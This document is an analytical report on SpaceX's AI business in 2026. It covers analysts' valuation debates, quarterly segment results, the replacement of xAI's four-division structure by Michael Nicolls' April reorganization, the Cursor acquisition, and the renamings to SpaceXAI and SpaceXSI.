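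Morningstar analysts Nicolas Owens and Suryansh Sharma saw no clear competitive advantage at xAI and thought it might destroy value. Their most optimistic case required a fully reusable Starship and profitable data centers in orbit, and they gave it a 7 percent chance. They expected the small number of available shares to push the price up at first and advised long-term investors to wait.

Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against overvalued companies, argued that xAI was turning from a developer of leading models into a company that rents out chips. He called this "a commodity business" that deserves a lower valuation.

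Supporters replied that the Anthropic and Google contracts showed xAI had something valuable to sell, and that Starlink gave SpaceX a solid, profitable base. Goldman Sachs projected revenue of $474 billion by 2030, and Morgan Stanley projected $330 billion. Both banks were leading the share sale and earned fees from it, so their forecasts deserve less weight than those of analysts with no financial interest in the sale.

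### The results since the listing

| 2026 | January–March | April–June | July–September |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $0.82 billion | $2.56 billion | $7.56 billion |
| AI operating result | –$2.47 billion | –$1.26 billion | Probably about +$1 billion |
| AI capital spending | $7.72 billion | $15.83 billion | $16.44 billion |
| Starlink segment's operating profit | $1.19 billion | $1.7 billion | $2.37 billion |
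| SpaceX's operating result | –$1.94 billion | –$0.14 billion | +$2.79 billion |

The AI segment's third-quarter profit is an estimate. The figures in Gerut leave $0.42 billion of operating profit for the AI and space segments together. The space segment lost about $0.6 billion in the second quarter. If it lost the same amount in the third, the AI segment made about $1 billion. SpaceX's net income of $4.4 billion exceeded its operating profit, so at least $1.6 billion came from outside its ordinary operations.

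These results are evidence for the supporters' claim that the contracts were valuable. In nine months, the AI segment took in $10.9 billion, more than three times its revenue for all of 2025. It also appears to have become profitable much sooner than its early losses suggested. By mid-August, analysts had raised their forecast for SpaceX's 2026 revenue to $45.9 billion (S&P Global, 2026), and third-quarter results then beat their expectations.

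Chanos was right that the growth would come from cloud contracts, which brought in $1.6 billion of the $2.56 billion in the second quarter. A single customer, apparently Anthropic, accounted for 19.5 percent of SpaceX's total revenue. His view that this is a low-value business has not held up so far, because chips are scarce and rents are high. But a few good quarters during a shortage don't establish what the business will earn once supply catches up.

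Damodaran's doubt about the $26 trillion market also still applies. At the third-quarter rate, the AI segment brings in about $30 billion a year, or 0.1 percent of that market. Most of the growth came from infrastructure, which made up only 9 percent of SpaceX's claimed AI market. Much less came from business applications, which made up 86 percent. EconoTimes notes that SpaceX did not disclose how much of its AI revenue came from outside the technology industry. The analyst Craig Moffett argues that SpaceX will need customers outside that industry to justify what it is building.

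Morningstar's concern about destroying value is harder to test. The AI segment spent $40 billion on equipment and buildings in nine months, nearly four times its revenue. SpaceX as a whole used $16 billion of cash in the second quarter alone, according to Peers in *SpaceX Reports Lots of Red Ink and Makes Big Promises*. Analysts expect its capital spending to rise from about $70 billion this year to $197 billion in 2028. Operating profit includes only a small part of that cost now, because SpaceX spreads it over the years it uses the equipment. If the chips lose value faster than SpaceX assumes, today's reported profits are too high.

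The share price has not settled the argument either. Morningstar was right that patient investors would get a better price, since the August block sold for about $107. But that price was close to Damodaran's estimate and far above Morningstar's estimate of $60.

Starlink's profits have grown quickly, but its subscriber numbers are behind the supporters' forecast of nearly 17 million by the end of 2026. It had 12 million subscribers at the end of June and added 1.6 million consumer subscribers in the third quarter, fewer than the 2.29 million analysts expected. It would have to add about 3.4 million in the fourth quarter to reach the forecast.

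The banks' forecasts imply even faster growth. From $45.9 billion in 2026, SpaceX's revenue would have to grow by about 64 percent a year for four years to reach Morgan Stanley's figure for 2030, and by 79 percent a year to reach Goldman's. To reach Musk's own target of $1 trillion, it would have to more than double every year.

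## How long did the four-division structure last?

The four divisions lasted 59 days at most. Musk presented them on 10 February, and on 10 April xAI adopted a structure organized mainly by stage of work, with separate leaders for training models and for turning them into products. By then xAI had reportedly paused Macrohard, and three of the four division heads had left.

### "Not built right first time around"

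On Thursday, 12 March, 30 days after the meeting, Musk wrote on X that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, Bloomberg Law reported. Guodong Zhang announced his exit the same day.

The post did not set out a new structure, and xAI had no settled one for the next four weeks. An organization chart that Wayt updated on 27 February still showed Toby Pohlen's bigger role, though he had left the day before. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* describes near-constant change after the co-founders' exits, with Musk at times managing dozens of people directly. A weekly half-hour conversation with each of 40 direct reports would take 20 hours, and Musk was also running Tesla and SpaceX.

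### The April reorganization

In April, Michael Nicolls, the SpaceX executive in charge of Starlink, also became president of xAI. He told staff in a memo that the company was "clearly behind" its competitors, and he put new people in charge of most of the work, effective immediately.

| Work | Leader from April | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data | Devendra Chaplot | Joined in March; formerly at Facebook and Thinking Machines |
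| Post-training, including reinforcement learning | Aditya Gupta | – |
| Post-training for coding | Beibin Li | Formerly at Microsoft and Meta |
| Image and video training | Xuhui Jia and Yukun Zhu | Jia formerly at Google DeepMind |
| Training tools and data pipelines | Aman Madaan | Head of Grok and voice in February |
| Products: Grok, voice and Imagine | Andrew Milich and Jason Ginsberg | Joined from Cursor in March |
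| Data | Matt Monson | Director of Starlink software |
| Computing infrastructure | Daniel Dueri | Director of software engineering at SpaceX |
| Physical infrastructure | Jake Palmer | – |

Under the February structure, one person was responsible for both what a model could do in a particular field and the product built on it. Nicolls split those jobs in April. For example, if Grok's voice mode kept misunderstanding drivers, Madaan's division could have changed both the training and the app in February. From April, Milich and Ginsberg could have changed the app, but they would have needed Gupta's team to retrain the model, or Chaplot's if the fault came from pre-training.

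The new arrangement required more handovers, but it needed fewer specialists because one post-training team could improve the model behind several products. This helped xAI, which had just lost many researchers. The arrangement also gave xAI someone other than Musk who could decide whose work went first, a question nobody had answered at the February meeting.

Coding kept some independence because it had its own post-training leader. Business Insider lists only Grok, voice and Imagine under Milich and Ginsberg, so it is unclear who was responsible for the coding product. Macrohard does not appear among the new assignments.

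Nicolls also called the training performance of xAI's computers "embarrassingly low" and planned to improve it significantly within two months. Engineers often measure training performance as the share of a chip's maximum speed that goes into useful calculations, which is about 40 percent for a well-run H100. If poor software halves that share, a training run takes twice as long. Having a million H100 equivalents was therefore less of an advantage than it sounded in February.

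It is unclear whether Nicolls met his two-month goal, but the company was still replacing major parts of its training software in the autumn.

xAI's finance chief, Anthony Armstrong, left in April too. Armstrong had been reporting to SpaceX's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, since at least February. A commentator quoted by CFO Dive thought that Armstrong, whose experience was in banking, may always have been a transitional hire. Bankers are most useful while a company is raising money, and SpaceX had taken over that job. No successor is known.

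### New names and new managers

Not every later announcement changed how people worked.

| 2026 | Announcement or event | Change in practice | Change of name or legal form |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Musk says xAI will stop being a separate company | About ten layoffs and a reorganized Grok team | Planned absorption into SpaceX |
| July | xAI becomes SpaceXAI | None known | New name and logo |
| August | Cursor joins | Cursor's staff and products come under SpaceX; Michael Truell gets a senior post | Cursor's company becomes a subsidiary |
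| September | Musk replaces data center leaders | Managers from the rocket and Starlink businesses take over | None |
| October | SpaceXAI becomes SpaceXSI | None known | New name for the brand and the legal entity |
| November | Most of the Imagine team loses their jobs | A few people keep the product running | None |
| 30 November | Cursor becomes Grok Build | xAI's terminal agent switches to Cursor's agent software | New product name |

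Musk's statement in May was not literally true, because the AI business is still a separate limited liability company, which SpaceX owns. Musk evidently meant that SpaceX would run it as an internal division. SpaceX had been moving in that direction since April, when its managers took over much of the infrastructure work.

The xAI account on X announced the new name in July, five months after the merger, according to *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (Moon, 2026). The renaming is not known to have moved any team or changed anyone's manager.

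Cursor's arrival in August made a much larger difference. On the day the purchase closed, Musk told Cursor's staff in a video meeting that SpaceX's AI unit had fallen behind its competitors and that he was not used to losing, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*. Nicolls had told xAI's staff much the same in April. Grok had improved a great deal in the four months he had managed the unit since then, but the unit was still behind.

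Cursor's staff may already have been working on more than coding. When it announced the purchase, Cursor (2026) said it had progressed from completing lines of code to "building AI teammates", and linked to Grok Bot. SpaceXAI had released Grok Bot three days earlier, so Cursor's engineers probably helped to build it.

By some accounts, Truell, Cursor's co-founder and chief, became chief product officer. Ehsan calls him senior vice president of AI software in December. These may be two names for the same job, or his title may have changed. Milich and Ginsberg worked for Truell's company before joining xAI, but it is unclear whether they now report to him.

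The Cursor team has a strong reason to stay. Ehsan reports that SpaceX granted its members $23.4 billion in stock awards that depend on their future work. Stock awards did not keep xAI's original division heads, but the Cursor team also arrived together under its own leader.

In September, Musk replaced several leaders of the team that builds the data centers. The Information's *SpaceX Shakes Up Data Center Leadership After Aggressive Build-Out* reports that this followed civil engineering concerns. Palmer had left in late July, less than four months after Nicolls put him in charge of physical infrastructure. Brent Mayo, who handled government relations for the Memphis site, had moved to OpenAI before that, according to 财联社's *星链大举扩张之际，关键高管宣布离开SpaceX* (2026).

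The new managers were rocket engineers, and their approach was very different from the fast construction that had made Colossus famous. The Information's *SpaceX Overhauls Data Center Build-Out, Potentially Slowing Expansion* suggests that this could delay new capacity. A delay would now affect SpaceX's tenants as well as Grok.

President Trump had ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and in response Musk said on 4 October that SpaceXAI would become SpaceXSI (Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*). The order covered government agencies, so SpaceX did not have to follow it. Musk had agreed to the name after a user on X asked about it, and Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, reported the next day that no date had been set for the change. The company renamed its X account within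 a week, and by the end of the month its legal name was SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC.

In mid-October the company also began selling X Premium, Grok and Cursor as a single monthly subscription. This step toward combining the products was unrelated to the new name.

When Cursor was renamed on 30 November, its desktop editor stayed much the same, but xAI's terminal agent switched to Cursor's agent software. The surviving coding product has xAI's name and mostly Cursor's technology.

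### The structure in December

No complete organization chart from the autumn is public. This table combines the latest information about each part of the company, some of which dates from April.

| In February | Head in February | Latest known arrangement | Still recognizable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grok and voice division** | Aman Madaan | One product team, with separate teams to train the models | Partly |
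| **Coding division** | Manuel Kroiss, working with Guodong Zhang | Grok Build, with Cursor's staff; Truell leads AI software | Yes, with new leaders |
| **Imagine division** | Guodong Zhang | A few people; leader unclear | Barely |
| **Macrohard division** | Toby Pohlen | No known team at SpaceXSI; Tesla is developing Digital Optimus | No |
| Expert tutors | Diego Pasini | Jack Garabedian, formerly at Starlink, since June | Yes |
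| Machine-learning and data infrastructure | Manuel Kroiss | Divided among Madaan, Monson and Dueri in April | Partly |
| Physical plant | Not announced | Managers from SpaceX's rocket and Starlink businesses | Yes |

None of the February division heads is known to still hold that job. Madaan was the only one still at xAI in April.

The turnover especially disrupted Imagine. Zhang led it for a month after the February reorganization. In April, Nicolls split its work between a product team and a training team with different leaders. The Information reported that the November layoffs removed most of the team within a week.

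Nicolls is still listed as president of SpaceXSI, but he also continues to run Starlink, which had 13.6 million subscribers by the autumn. On 27 November he sent an email about major organizational changes at Starlink and confirmed that Chad Gibbs, a vice president whose duties included sales, supply chains and customer support, was leaving. SpaceX had not named a successor, so Nicolls may have less time for AI in the coming months. The email is not known to have changed anything at SpaceXSI.

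### A planned rebuild or a failed structure?

In March, Musk wrote that he was rebuilding xAI and compared the process with an earlier one at Tesla. The February reorganization may therefore have been the first stage of a rebuild he had already planned, or it may have failed within weeks and he had to replace it.

Musk probably intended from the beginning to bring xAI under closer SpaceX control, as buyers often do with companies they acquire. That would explain the steady arrival of managers from his other companies. Armstrong was already working under SpaceX's finance chief in February. Tesla and SpaceX managers reviewed xAI's staff by mid-March, Nicolls took over in April, and a Starlink engineer took charge of the tutors in June.

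The four divisions are harder to explain as part of a plan. If Musk expected to replace them in April, he had little reason to put three co-founders in charge, present them in a public video and ask engineers to apply for jobs on their teams. He also said Macrohard would probably become xAI's most important project, but xAI reportedly paused it about a month later. At the February meeting he compared the company to a growing embryo, but he is not known to have mentioned a second stage of the reorganization.

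The comparison with Tesla does not help much either. Musk was probably thinking of 2007 and 2008, when Tesla's first car was late and far over budget and the company went through three chief executives before Musk took the job himself. Tesla rebuilt because it was in trouble. Quiroz-Gutierrez does write that Musk played down the exits as part of a planned reorganization, but bases this on Musk's February remark about people who suit a company's early stages, which does not describe a plan for what would follow.

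If the structure failed, that would help explain why Musk's public explanation changed in 30 days from healthy growth to a company that had been badly built. It would also explain why Nicolls took training away from the product teams and put three of the products under one pair of leaders. A second stage of the same plan would more likely have kept the divisions and strengthened them.

Parts of the February structure survived. Grok and voice stayed together, coding remained a priority, and Madaan kept a senior job. The structure also did not cause every problem that appeared under it. Training software takes much longer than two months to build, so the poor performance Nicolls complained about almost certainly began before February. Some of the people who left in March had probably been exhausted for months.

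Musk probably planned to integrate xAI into SpaceX but did not plan to replace the four divisions so soon. An internal document from January or February describing the April structure would be strong evidence against this, but none is known. "Abandoned" is a more accurate description of the divisions than "failed", because two months was too short to find out whether they could have worked. Imagine and Macrohard lost their leaders within about a month, and training a large model can take longer than that.
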